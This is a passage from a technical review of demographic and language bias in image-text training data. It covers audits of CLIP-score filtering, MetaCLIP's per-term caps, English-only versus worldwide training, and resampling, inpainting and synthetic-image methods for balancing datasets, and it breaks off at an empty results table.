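*Who's in and who's out?* audits this filter. The auditors applied the top-30% version to 12.8 million pairs sampled from CommonPool, which left 3.84 million. They compared pass rates, the percentage of each group's pairs that the filter kept. CommonPool has no demographic labels, so they searched the captions for identity words, ran Amazon's face-analysis service Rekognition on 100,000 images, detected the language of the captions and looked up where the websites were based.

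Captions with the words "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual", "transgender" or "homosexual" passed much less often than captions with other identity words. The paper gives most of these rates only in a graph, but reports that 61% of captions with "woman" or "women" passed, about twice the average for all pairs. Captions with identity words are mostly English descriptions of people, which CLIP handles well, so a lower pass rate than similar captions does not necessarily mean that LGBTQ+ captions passed less often than the average pair. One possible reason for the lower rate is that photographs rarely show a person's sexual orientation, so few closely match a word like "bisexual".

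For gender, the auditors used about 11,000 images in which Rekognition found exactly one face. Men outnumbered women by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. The share of men rose from about 59% to 62%, more than 3 points further from an equal split. The auditors call this pattern, in which an already scarce group loses more, exclusion amplification. They checked it with a second method that compared each face with photographs of 597 people who had stated their own gender and race. This method showed a smaller gap in the same direction, with the filter keeping 27.6% of the men's pictures and 24.9% of the women's.

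The gender gap depended on age. Among people under 20, girls and women outnumbered boys and men, and their pictures passed filtering more often. Above that age, the pattern reversed, and pictures of older women had especially low pass rates.

Race does not fit the pattern of exclusion amplification. The second method labelled 66.8% of the faces White, but pictures of people labelled White passed less often than pictures of people labelled Latino or Black. Pictures of people labelled Asian passed least often. The race labels are rough, since the method correctly labelled 90.6% of the reference photographs overall but only 65% of those of Latina women.

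The differences between languages were larger. English captions made up 35.5% of a sample of 100,000, and 48% of them passed the filter. The overall pass rate was 30%, so the rate for all other languages combined was about 20%, and English made up roughly 57% of the filtered data. Western European languages such as Spanish, Dutch and French had the highest pass rates after English. Pairs from websites in non-Western countries also passed less often. The differences between countries were smaller among English captions alone, so language probably accounts for much of the geographic skew.

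A CLIP filter can also strengthen stereotypes. If CLIP associates technology with men, a picture of a man with "technology" in its caption will tend to score higher than a similar picture of a woman. In CommonPool, captions with "technology" or "career" passed the filter more often when they also contained male words, and captions with "queen" or "girl" passed more often when they also contained female words. But the auditors listed the 20 words with the largest gaps in each direction, and a word needed to appear in only 100 captions to qualify. Some words probably made the lists by chance, possibly including "Texas" and "comfortable" on the male list.

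These figures do not prove that CLIP would score the same picture lower if it showed a woman instead of a man. The scores may differ because pictures of women appear more often on websites with poor captions. The filtered data would have the same composition in either case, but the remedy would differ, because a less biased CLIP model would not improve bad captions.

### What the filter let through

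Stock-photo websites had the highest pass rate of any type of website, 20 percentage points above the next. Their captions describe the pictures in plain English because customers search for them that way. Shops, some American and British news sites, and a marketplace where teachers sell worksheets also had high pass rates. Much of this material is under copyright, and some of the stock photographs were thumbnails without a watermark.

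The CLIP filter did little to remove sexual content. CommonPool's curators had already applied a separate filter for it, but the auditors still traced 4,104 of about 400,000 pairs to websites that the internet company Cloudflare classifies as pornographic, violent or extremist. The CLIP filter kept 1,038 of these, or 25%, compared with 30% of all pairs. At that rate, about 33 million pairs from such websites would remain in the full pool of 12.8 billion. This is unsurprising, since an accurate caption of a pornographic picture is a good match by CLIP's standard. The filter did remove most explicit captions, keeping only 11 of 211.

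### Filtering and stereotyped associations

The audit examined data, not models. Ghate and colleagues looked for the effect in models, using embedding association tests, which measure whether a model places one group closer to pleasant things than another. For a picture or phrase $w$, let $A$ be a set of pleasant words or images and $B$ a set of unpleasant ones. With $\bar{c}_A(w)$ and $\bar{c}_B(w)$ for the average cosine similarity of $w$ to the members of each set, the preference of $w$ is

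$$s(w)=\bar{c}_A(w)-\bar{c}_B(w),$$

and the bias between groups $X$ and $Y$ is the standardised difference

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w)}.$$

Ghate and colleagues ran 26 such tests on each of 131 models and estimated how much $d$ depended on the training data, allowing for the models' size and architecture. They compared each dataset with Conceptual 12M (CC12M), a small dataset whose curators had replaced people's names with a neutral marker. Bias was highest with data selected by data filtering networks (DFN), neural networks trained to pick good image-text pairs. This data raised $d$ by 0.61 relative to CC12M. The researchers conclude that sophisticated filtering tends to go with more bias, and that bias often rises with a model's performance on 35 standard tasks, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

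These correlations are weaker evidence about people than they seem, because nearly all the high ones came from the eight of 26 tests that don't involve people. Those tests compare flowers with insects (correlations of 0.44 to 0.69) or musical instruments with weapons (0.71 to 0.82). A model that places flowers closer to pleasant words than it places insects has learned how people talk about them, so better models naturally do this more. For race, only the tests with images alone gave a significant correlation, of 0.35.

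The significant correlations for gender were negative, at −0.51 and −0.27. A positive $d$ means the model places women closer to pleasant things, so the better models tended to favour women less. Ghate and colleagues interpret this as a growing preference for men. But the average gender bias across all models was 0.36 in favour of women, so a lower value could also mean that a model is closer to treating men and women equally.

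The estimate for DFN has a similar weakness because it pools tests about people with tests about flowers and weapons. Part of the 0.61 may reflect better knowledge of the world.

### Filtering and the worst-served group

Sarridis and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about curated data using a different measure, worst-group accuracy. They divided the test pictures into groups and took the lowest zero-shot accuracy among them, so a model scores well only if it is accurate for every group.

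UrbanCars, one of the two bias tests that Sarridis and colleagues used, does not involve demographic groups. Each picture is a composite of a car, a city or country background, and another object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The model must decide whether the car is a typical city car or a typical country car, which is hardest when the background and the object both point to the wrong answer. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a version of the DFN data, scored 78.7% on the worst group of pictures, compared with 54.1% for models trained on "CommonCrawl-2.5B", which the paper describes as unfiltered. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the 25-point gap to curation alone.

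That dataset was almost certainly curated too. All 194 models came from the public OpenCLIP collection, where the models trained on 2.5 billion Common Crawl pairs are the larger versions of Meta's MetaCLIP. Meta balanced their training data by search term, capping each term at 170,000 pairs. The paper lists other MetaCLIP datasets separately but not this one, which suggests that the researchers took "fullcc" in the models' names to mean the full, unfiltered crawl.

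The comparison is therefore between two kinds of curation, and it also reflects a difference in training method, because DFNDR-2B comes from the MobileCLIP2 project, which changed both. Models trained on the ordinary DFN-2B data averaged 62.8%. Using them in the comparison instead reduces the gap to 9 points, which is less than the spread among models trained on the same dataset.

The other test, CelebA, does involve gender. The models had to tell whether celebrities had blond hair, and they usually did worst on blond men, who are rare. The results for the two datasets were nearly equal, at 78.0% and 77.7%.

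The table combines the two studies for the main sources of data. The second column gives the increase in $d$ relative to CC12M with its 95% interval, and the last two columns give worst-group accuracy:

| Source | Added bias in Ghate and colleagues | Dataset in Sarridis and colleagues | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFN | 0.61 (0.38 to 0.84) | DFN-5B | 86.2% | 77.0% |
| CommonPool | 0.40 (0.19 to 0.61) | CommonPool-12.8B | 82.1% | 60.8% |
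| DataComp | 0.36 (0.15 to 0.57) | DataComp-1B | 81.1% | 62.0% |
| LAION | 0.33 (0.13 to 0.54) | LAION-2B | 76.0% | 62.2% |
| MetaCLIP | 0.31 (0.10 to 0.53) | MetaCLIP-400M | 74.7% | 47.5% |

DFN data rank highest for both bias and worst-group accuracy. These results are compatible because a model can classify everyone's hair colour correctly and still associate one group with unpleasant things. Training on cleaner image-text pairs teaches a model more precisely what "blond" looks like, which helps it classify a blond man correctly. It can also teach the model more precisely which people appear with pleasant and unpleasant words on the web.

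Neither study isolates the effect of filtering. DataComp's filtered subsets come from CommonPool, and the two differ little in the table. The names are also misleading, because some "CommonPool" models were trained on filtered data. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) lists several, including one trained on only the 384 million pairs with the highest CLIP scores out of 1.28 billion.

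Wang and colleagues ran a more informative, controlled comparison. They used OpenAI's CLIP to select 5 billion English pairs from their 100 billion, drew another 5 billion English pairs without a quality filter, and selected a third set of the same size with a filter trained on their own web data. They trained the same type of model on each set. The CLIP filter gave the best results on standard benchmarks such as ImageNet, but both filtered sets did worse than the unfiltered one on tests of cultural diversity. The team also found that filters can hurt fairness. Since the sets matched in size and language, the filters must have caused most of the difference.

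### Capping the pairs per search term: MetaCLIP

MetaCLIP selects pairs without any model's judgement of quality. Its developers wanted to reconstruct OpenAI's unpublished data, so for their own dataset of 400 million pairs they used the same kind of list of search terms and the same cap of 20,000 pairs per term. The method has three steps:

1. Search every English caption for terms on the list, and drop pairs that match none.
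2. Count the matches $n_k$ for each term $k$.
3. Give each term a selection probability of $p_k=\min(1,\,t/n_k)$, where $t$ is the cap, and keep a pair if at least one of its terms selects it.

A caption that matches the set of terms $K$ stays with probability

$$1-\prod_{k\in K}(1-p_k).$$

The method keeps every pair with a rare term and removes most pairs with only common terms, so that a few popular subjects don't dominate the data. A model trained on the result reached 70.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 68.3% for OpenAI's CLIP model of the same size.

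Like OpenAI's cap, this balances words rather than people. Suppose a million captions match "doctor" and no other term, and 700,000 of the pictures show men while the other 300,000 show women. Each pair has a 2% chance of being kept, which leaves about 14,000 pictures of men and 6,000 of women, so the share of men is still 70%.

Including terms for people does not solve this problem. If "man" and "woman" are both on the list, each selects only about 20,000 of the 400 million pairs, and neither affects pictures whose captions do not mention gender. Names could make the skew worse. A doctor with a Wikipedia article may have their own term and keep all their pictures, so if Wikipedia covers more male doctors than female ones, the share of men would rise. In Ghate and colleagues' results, MetaCLIP has the lowest bias of the five sources in the table, but the intervals overlap so much that this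 could be chance.

Captions also describe pictures incompletely. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) points out that balancing captions balances the images only if the two match perfectly. It therefore combines MetaCLIP's method with a second selection step that groups similar images into clusters and samples from each. This could preserve unusual pictures of doctors that have ordinary captions. But the clusters reflect overall visual similarity, so they may not correspond to gender or skin tone.

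MetaCLIP's first version also inherited the restriction to English, a more drastic filter. MetaCLIP 2 later extended the method to captions from around the world.

### Training on worldwide data, then on English

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of restricting training data to English by training SigLIP models on three versions of WebLI: only pairs with English captions, pairs in all languages, and the same worldwide pairs with their captions machine-translated into English. The translated version separates the effect of more varied pictures from that of more languages. The team trained three models per version, each on 10 billion pairs.

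The tests included Dollar Street, GeoDE and a set of 1,542 pictures of landmarks in 84 countries. The results were (in percent, with recall at 1 for COCO):

| Test | English only | Worldwide | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| GeoDE | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Landmarks | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO, image to caption | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
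| COCO, caption to image | 42.9 | 38.1 | 37.8 |

The English-only models were better on ImageNet and COCO, whose pictures come mostly from Western countries, and worse on everything else tested. They tended to mistake foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries, such as the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto. A developer who looked only at ImageNet and COCO would conclude that the English filter improves the model.

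The effect on poor households is larger than the averages show. On Dollar Street, the English-only model recognised 29.9% of objects from homes with a monthly income below $200 and 62.4% of those from the richest homes, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated worldwide data, the gap shrank to 27.4 points, so most of it remained. Much of the web's content comes from people who can afford cameras and internet access, whatever their language.

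The image encoder also captured more geographic information when trained on translated worldwide data. In another test, the team fitted a simple classifier to the encoder's vectors to predict the country where each GeoDE picture was taken, using up to 25 examples per country. The classifier was right for 36.5% of pictures with this encoder, compared with 23.2% with the English-only encoder. The test uses no captions, so the difference must come from the visual features.

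To avoid the loss on ImageNet, Pouget and colleagues suggest training on worldwide data first and on English data for a short time at the end. They compared this with the reverse order and with mixing the two kinds of data throughout. All the worldwide data here had translated captions:

| Training data | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.8 | 70.4 |
| Worldwide only | 49.5 | 68.2 |
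| Worldwide for 5/6 of training, then English | 45.9 | 70.3 |
| English for 5/6 of training, then worldwide | 46.2 | 68.5 |
| Mixed, 5 parts English to 1 part worldwide | 46.4 | 70.3 |
| Mixed, equal parts | 48.3 | 69.7 |

Ending with English restored the accuracy on ImageNet but kept only a little over a third of the gain on landmarks. As with representation bias in the CLIP experiments, the data at the end of training had a disproportionate effect. An equal mix kept about 80% of the gain and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points, which looks like the better compromise for a new model. If a worldwide model already exists, though, a short English stage of 50,000 steps is often enough, whereas training a new model takes about 610,000. SigLIP 2's mixture of languages follows the same line of research.

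Pouget and colleagues measured the smaller income gap in the model without the English stage, so it is uncertain how much of that improvement remains when the stage is added. The landmark results suggest that much of it may be lost. Pouget and colleagues also distinguish cultural diversity from social stereotypes, which they did not test for, and a model that recognises stoves in Burundi as well as in Canada may still associate cooking with women.

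When the team also removed about 60% of the pairs with a quality filter trained on worldwide data, the translated version still did better on Dollar Street (48.3% against 46.1%) and worse on ImageNet (66.3% against 67.0%). The two versions were practically equal on GeoDE.

### A hundred billion pairs without a quality filter

A developer who does not filter can also collect more data. Wang and colleagues found that going from 10 to 100 billion pairs made no significant difference on standard benchmarks (p = 0.9) but clearly improved results on tests of cultural diversity (p = 0.002). With the same amount of computation, their medium-sized model's accuracy at guessing where a Dollar Street picture came from rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. A good explanation is that the larger dataset has more examples of rare things. A type of dance that appears in one of every hundred million pairs would appear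 about 100 times in the smaller dataset and 1,000 times in the larger one.

Wang and colleagues report that the larger dataset reduced differences in accuracy between groups, but their figures support this better for regions than for incomes. On GeoDE, the gap between regions fell by 0.3 to 1.2 points across the three model sizes. On Dollar Street, the gap between income levels fell by 0.9 points for the smallest and largest models but rose by 0.6 points for the middle one. Together with the unchanged gender bias, this suggests that a larger dataset helps with things that are rare on the web but does little to offset the overrepresentation of some groups there.

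### Changing the filter

Developers are unlikely to give up quality filters, because the filters improve the benchmark scores they care about, but they could correct the filters' errors. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) does this for language by translating all non-English captions in a pool of 128 million DataComp pairs into English before calculating the similarity scores. The filter then no longer rejects a good caption just because it is in Swahili.

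Another option is to set a separate threshold for each group, which *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) suggests to maintain diversity. If the developer kept the top 30% of pairs in every language, English would remain at 35.5% of CommonPool instead of rising to about 57%. Captions in languages that CLIP handles poorly would have to be translated first, because their scores are a poor measure of a pair's quality. For gender, the developer would also need labels for the people in the pictures, as M4 does. With equal pass rates, men would still make up 59% of the single faces in CommonPool.

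The same paper warns about filters that learn from their own selections. Its method trains a model on the data, uses the model to choose better data and repeats the process. Such a model tends to choose examples that fit what it has already learned, so a group that it recognises poorly could lose more pictures in every round. The method counters this by mixing other data back in.

No audit has yet compared the main image-text filters on the same pairs. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) did this for text, running seven filters on the same samples of Common Crawl and counting how many mentions of Western and post-colonial men and women each one removed. A similar test could run a CLIP filter, a data filtering network and MetaCLIP's cap on one sample of CommonPool and compare their pass rates.

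## Balancing caption datasets by resampling and by editing images

Developers can balance web-scale data only roughly, because they have to estimate who is in the pictures. Smaller datasets such as COCO, for which people labelled the objects and wrote the captions, allow nearly exact balance. Experiments on them differ from web-scale pretraining in that they use thousands of images instead of hundreds of millions, and most start from a network already trained on other pictures. But they can test whether a model still relies on gender when its training labels no longer reveal it.

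### Equal numbers for every label

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, trained networks to recognise objects in COCO and activities in imSitu, a set of photographs that each have one activity label, such as "cooking". They balanced the data by dropping pictures until no label $y$ appeared with one gender more than $\alpha$ times as often as with the other:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}<\frac{n_{\text{men}}(y)}{n_{\text{women}}(y)}<\alpha.$$

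Balancing by resampling is easy in imSitu. It is harder in COCO because a picture can show several objects, so removing a picture of a man with a bicycle may also remove a backpack and upset the balance for backpacks. The researchers therefore went through the objects repeatedly until all of them met the limit. In the strictest version, the ratio was at most 1.08, and 6,156 of 22,826 pictures remained.

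The remaining bias is measured by how well a second network, the attacker, learns to guess a person's gender from the list of labels alone. Dataset leakage is the percentage of correct guesses when the attacker sees the true labels, and model leakage is the percentage when it sees the model's predicted labels. The attacker saw equal numbers of men and women, so guessing at random gives 50%.

Random mistakes in the predictions would hide some of the gender information in the labels. For a fair comparison, the researchers flipped true labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the model's predictions. With $a$ for this accuracy, the amplification is

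$$\Delta=\lambda_{\text{model}}(a)-\lambda_{\text{dataset}}(a).$$

The results were as follows, with leakage in percent and accuracy as mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100:

| Training data | Pictures | Dataset leakage | Model leakage | Amplification | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 9.9 | 58.2 |
| COCO, ratio up to 2 | 15,473 | 56.8 | 64.5 | 9.7 | 56.2 |
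| COCO, nearly equal | 6,156 | 53.2 | 63.2 | 10.4 | 48.2 |
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 68.3 | 76.9 | 20.5 | 41.0 |
| imSitu, nearly equal | 14,684 | 54.0 | 74.8 | 21.6 | 34.6 |

After balancing, gender was almost impossible to predict from COCO's labels, but the attacker still guessed it correctly from the model's predictions 63% of the time. Amplification was as large as before. Wang and colleagues attribute this to features that stayed unbalanced because they weren't labelled, such as children in pictures of cooking.

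Balancing did reduce model leakage on COCO, from about 20 points above chance to 13. Most of that reduction came from limiting the ratio to 2, which lowered mAP by two points. Making the numbers nearly equal lowered mAP by another eight points and reduced leakage by only about one more. The smaller dataset probably explains much of the lost accuracy, but the researchers did not train on a random subset of the same size to check. On imSitu, leakage hardly fell.

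The method may overstate the amplification because the attacker received yes-or-no labels for the dataset but raw scores, which contain more information, for the model. A model that correctly finds no tie in a picture may still give "tie" a higher score for a man than for a woman.

The researchers also penalized the model during training for internal features from which another network could predict gender. On COCO, the penalty alone reduced amplification to 4.6 points, with an mAP of 56.4. Combining it with balanced data reduced amplification to 2.5 points, but mAP fell to 43.7. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend this kind of combination for CLIP.

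### Keeping the scene and replacing the person

Balancing each object separately can leave combinations of objects unbalanced. Suppose a dataset shows 100 men and 100 women. Fifty men appear with both a dog and a pizza and 50 with neither, while 50 women appear with only a dog and 50 with only a pizza. Each object is equally common for both genders, yet the combination always reveals the person's gender. Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, add that resampling cannot correct unlabelled properties, such as an image's colours or the distance between a person and an object.

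Their alternative is inpainting, in which an image generator fills in a masked part of a picture. They masked the person in each COCO picture and had a diffusion model draw a new one, once from a caption with "woman" and once from the same caption with "man". Every scene then appears once with each gender, so any property $a$ of the scene is equally common for both, whether or not it has a label:

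$$p(a\mid\text{woman})=p(a\mid\text{man})=p(a).$$

They replaced the original person in both versions, because altering real people's appearance without their consent raises ethical concerns.

The guarantee covers only what lies outside the mask. The generator chooses the clothes and often the objects in the person's hands, and it may choose them stereotypically. Hirota and colleagues therefore generated 30 versions per gender and ranked them by three scores:

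- how well the image matches its caption, according to CLIP;
- how closely the objects that a detector finds in the new image agree with those in the original;
- how similar the colours are after shrinking both images to 14 by 14 pixels.

They kept the version with the lowest sum of ranks. To check the selection, they asked crowd workers to compare edits of 300 pictures with the originals. The workers found the clothing and held objects similar in 57% of the selected edits, compared with 9% of edits chosen without filters. For colours, the figures were 46% and 7%. The filters helped a lot, but many of the selected edits still changed something besides gender.

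### Results against resampling

Hirota and colleagues compared their edited data with sub-sampling and with over-sampling, which repeats pictures from scarce combinations of gender and object. All tests used real photographs. Leakage here is the model's leakage minus the dataset's, without the adjustment for accuracy. The ratio comes from a separate test, in which the model had to guess the gender of people hidden behind a mask. It compares the number of guesses for the two genders, so 1 means no preference. The results for a ResNet-50 network on COCO and on Open Images, a larger photo collection, were:

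| Training data | COCO: mAP | COCO: ratio | COCO: leakage | Open Images: mAP | Open Images: ratio | Open Images: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4 | 6.3 | 13.4 | 42.3 | 5.2 | 18.9 |
| Over-sampling | 62.6 | 3.8 | 9.7 | 38.5 | 3.3 | 15.0 |
| Sub-sampling | 58.3 | 2.0 | 12.2 | 38.3 | 2.2 | 18.3 |
| Original plus edited | 66.9 | 4.6 | 8.1 | 42.0 | 1.9 | 16.0 |
| Edited only | 66.0 | 1.1 | 7.5 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 14.6 |

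Training on edited pictures alone nearly halved leakage on COCO and lowered mAP by less than half a point. Editing's clearest advantage over resampling is accuracy, since it neither drops scenes nor repeats a few pictures many times. Its advantage in leakage is less consistent. On Open Images, training on edited data produced only slightly less leakage than over-sampling with this network, and more with Swin-T (17.6 against 16.1).

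A model that cannot see the person will tend to guess the gender that was more common in training. The edited data contains equal numbers of each gender by construction, so a ratio near 1 may partly reflect that balance, not just weaker links between gender and surroundings.

For image captioning, the team hid gendered words and measured how much more the generated captions revealed about gender than human captions did. With the ClipCap captioning model, this excess fell from 2.2 to 0.3 with edited data but rose to 3.5 with over-sampling and 4.1 with sub-sampling. But resampling reduced the excess for the other two captioning models.

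Unlike M4, editing works without labels for the sensitive attribute, because the developer only needs to locate the people in each picture. COCO's training pictures have no skin-tone labels, but the team could create a lighter-skinned and a darker-skinned version of each. Skin-tone leakage fell in all three classifiers, for example from 7.1 to 3.7 in Swin-T.

### Edited pairs as a fairer test

Correlations between gender and setting in an image dataset also distort tests of bias. *Balancing the Picture* (Smith, Farinha and colleagues, 2023) reports that men are over-represented in COCO's sports scenes and women in its kitchens. If a search for "a person skateboarding" returns mostly men, the model may be biased toward men, or the collection may contain few images of women on skateboards.

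To separate the two, the researchers tested a search method that cannot have learned any gender stereotype. It only counts the words that a query shares with each picture's caption, and they had replaced all gendered words with neutral ones. They used MaxSkew to measure how over-represented the favoured gender was in the top 25 results. The search method scored 0.29 and CLIP scored 0.28. Using equal numbers of men and women only lowered the scores to 0.25 and 0.24, because the surroundings still differed.

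Smith and colleagues therefore built GenSynth, a test set of 3,973 image pairs that show the same scene once with a man and once with a woman. They used an image-editing model, InstructPix2Pix, to change only the part of the image containing the person, with instructions such as "Turn this person into a woman". They then found each edited person's nearest neighbours among CLIP's image vectors and kept the edit only if enough neighbours were real photographs and enough had the intended gender. This filtering raised the share of edits in which CLIP recognised the intended gender from 83.9% to 95.5%.

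Five CLIP-style models had MaxSkew scores between 0.23 and 0.29 on the original photographs and between 0.22 and 0.24 on GenSynth. Much of the apparent difference between the models therefore came from how they handled the surroundings. A model trained on balanced data could get a better score by responding differently to kitchens and skateboards, without treating men and women more equally. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* found a similar sensitivity in other tests, where even a shift in an image's hue affected the predictions.

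### Training on generated sets: SocialCounterfactuals

GenSynth is for testing, but *SocialCounterfactuals* (Howard, Madasu and colleagues, 2023) generated sets of pictures for training as well, and covered combinations of attributes. One set might show a construction worker in 12 versions, one for each combination of six races and two genders. Other sets vary physical characteristics. To keep the rest of the picture similar, the researchers shared attention maps, which link words to parts of the image, between the versions during some of the generation steps.

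They generated 5.4 million images for 260 occupations. Filters for caption match, explicit content and recognisable attributes reduced these to 170,832. In a sample of 100 sets, 97.5% of the images showed what their captions described.

Combinations of attributes matter because images that are balanced on one attribute can still be unbalanced on two taken together. For "doctor", CLIP's top 12 results from these images included slightly more women than men but no Black women.

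The team then fine-tuned CLIP on the race and gender sets, leaving out a fifth of the occupations for testing:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MaxSkew, generated pictures, race and gender | 1.02 | 0.77 |
| MaxSkew, VisoGender photographs, gender | 0.269 | 0.219 |
| MaxSkew, PATA photographs | 0.323 | 0.283 |
| ImageNet, zero-shot accuracy | 59.3% | 55.4% |
| Flickr30K, image to caption, recall at 1 | 67.1% | 69.2% |
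| Flickr30K, caption to image, recall at 1 | 69.4% | 67.3% |

On generated pictures, the most favoured combination of race and gender fell from about 2.8 times its fair share of the results to about 2.2 times. CLIP had not trained on the occupations in this test, so the improvement extended beyond the occupations it had trained on. The improvement was smaller on real photographs, at 19% for VisoGender and 12% for PATA, compared with 25% on the generated pictures. VisoGender and PATA also measure a simpler kind of bias, involving a single attribute, so the change from generated to real pictures may not be the only reason for the difference.

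The four-point loss of accuracy on ImageNet is considerable, though Howard and colleagues call it minimal. They suggest that mixing in real data might reduce it. They did not fine-tune a model on the same number of unbalanced generated images, so it is unclear how much of either change comes from balance and how much from training on generated images.

### Artefacts and inherited stereotypes

Mixing real and generated pictures can create a new shortcut. In the "original plus edited" data of Hirota and colleagues, each real picture is paired with an edited version that shows a person of the other gender. Since most of the originals show men, most of the edited versions show women. A model can then learn to associate the faint traces of inpainting with women.

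The researchers tested this by inpainting a random body part in real test pictures, without changing anyone's gender. The pictures had 2.3 men for every woman. The ResNet-50 trained on mixed data predicted 3.7 men per woman on the untouched pictures but only 1.5 on the inpainted ones. For Swin-T, the ratio fell from 3.2 to 0.6, so it predicted more women than men. The ratios barely changed for the models trained only on edited pictures, because both genders had the same artefacts in their training data.

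Another solution is to train on generated and real images at different times. *From Fake to Real* (2023) proposes pretraining a classifier on balanced generated images and then training it on real ones, so that it never has to distinguish between the two. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) also pretrains on group-balanced generated images before fine-tuning. For a CLIP-style model, a final stage on unbalanced real images could bring back representation bias, as it did in the CLIP experiments.

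Stereotypes are harder to neutralise than artefacts, because they differ between the groups. Smith and colleagues warn that an instruction to make someone look "more feminine" may add pink clothes, and that "more masculine" may add a beard. Their filter could add to the problem, because it accepts an image of a woman only if enough of its nearest neighbours also show women, which favours people who look typical of their gender. Even if the dataset then contains equal numbers of men and women in every scene, a model trained on it can still learn a narrow idea of what each looks like.

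CLIP's own bias can also limit the benefit of diverse images. *D3G* (2025) used generated pictures of many demographic groups to help CLIP classify images, but the pictures only partly offset CLIP's bias because its image encoder still did not weight the groups equally.

### Generated images and captions in pretraining

No one appears to have pretrained a CLIP-style model on images generated or edited to balance demographic groups. The closest experiment used generated images but did not balance them. *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (Chen, Hirota and colleagues, 2024) trained OpenCLIP on 2.8 million image-text pairs and replaced between 0% and 100% of the images with ones Stable Diffusion generated from the same captions. Retrieval accuracy hardly changed. Some gender gaps narrowed and an age gap widened, while half of the bias measurements showed no clear trend.

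Chen and colleagues suspect that blurred faces explain some of the improvement. Stable Diffusion often blurs faces in pictures of several people, and a model cannot learn much about gender from a blurred face. If they are right, better image generators could bring the bias back. The captions stayed the same, so the experiment gives little evidence about the effect of deliberately balanced prompts.

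Balanced prompts may not be enough to produce varied faces. In *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) prompted Flux.2, a recent image generator, for faces of specified ages, races and genders. The labels were fairly balanced, but the faces resembled one another much more than those from their own method, which first samples a numerical description of a face and then generates an image from it. The average distance from each face to its nearest neighbour was 0.20 with Flux.2 and 0.75 with their method.

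Their final dataset has 150,000 captioned images, about ten per imaginary person. Filtering out faulty and overly similar faces brought back some of the skew, because the faults were more common in some groups than in others. For age, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when all groups are equally common, rose from 0.0001 to 0.12. Existing photo datasets scored around 0.5 on average across age, race and gender.

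A face-recognition model trained on 500,000 images from the same method performed more evenly across racial groups than one trained on another synthetic dataset, Vec2Face. At a strict threshold, the group with the highest rate of missed matches had 1.10 times the overall rate, compared with 1.53 times for the Vec2Face model. But the first model was less accurate overall, and the two also differed in network and amount of training data, not only in balance.

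Editing web-scale data takes a lot of compute, but perhaps not too much for a large developer. Hirota and colleagues needed 72 hours on six GPUs for their COCO images, which include about 28,000 training pictures. At that rate, the 107.5 million LAION-400M images in which Girrbach and colleagues detected people would take about 31 years on six GPUs, or about 11 days on 6,000. Generating fewer than 60 candidates per picture would shorten this. Quality could be a bigger problem, since alt-text describes the people in a picture much less reliably than COCO's captions do.

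Rewriting captions takes fewer resources than editing images and is already common in pretraining, usually to add detail. It can make bias worse if it ignores gender. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) compared standard captions with longer ones enriched by language models. The enriched captions contained more gender bias and more often described things that were not in the picture. Models trained on them amplified the gender bias by a further 30.9% on average. Replacing gendered words with neutral ones, as Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tried for CLIP, would not remove stereotyped details that a captioning model adds about clothes or activities.

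## Why a model can stay biased after its data are balanced

Balancing reduced bias in most of the experiments but never removed it. On COCO, a second network could still guess people's gender from a classifier's predictions, even though the balanced labels contained almost no information about gender. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, worked out when removing a correlation from the data also removes it from the model, and tested their answer on small classifiers.

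### When balancing works

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. In a diagram for photographs of people at work, one arrow runs from a person's occupation to the tools in the picture, and another runs from the person's gender to their face and hair. Gender and occupation also share causes that the pictures don't show, such as upbringing and hiring practices. These shared causes create the correlation between gender and occupation that a developer wants the model to ignore.

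Schrouff and colleagues divide the model's input into three parts. Core features, such as tools, depend on the label but not the sensitive attribute. Other features, such as a beard, depend only on the attribute. Entangled features, such as a uniform cut differently for men and women, depend on both.

Balancing gives each example with label $y$ and attribute $z$ the weight

$$w(y,z)=\frac{P(y)\,P(z)}{P(y,z)},$$

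so combinations that are more common than chance would predict lose weight and rare ones gain it. The best possible model on the balanced data will rely only on core features if two conditions hold in the original data:

- Among people with the same label, the core features do not depend on the attribute. For example, male and female engineers have the same tools.
- Among people with the same attribute, the remaining features carry no information about the label or the core features. For example, hairstyle does not reveal which women are engineers.

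Under certain conditions, the best possible model trained on balanced data stays equally accurate if the correlation between label and attribute later changes. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so balancing may also work without them. A real model must also come close to the best possible one. Its internal features have to keep the core information separate enough for the last layers to ignore everything else, and balancing alone cannot ensure this separation.

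The team tested the simplest case with handwritten digits. The model had to tell low digits from high ones, and coloured noise at the top of the image played the role of the sensitive attribute. The noise was red for 95% of the low digits and 10% of the high ones. The table includes this test and three harder ones. "Even mix" means test data with no correlation between label and attribute, and the gap is the average difference in predictions between groups with the same true label:

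| Task and training data | Accuracy, same mix as training | Accuracy, even mix | Worst group, even mix | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
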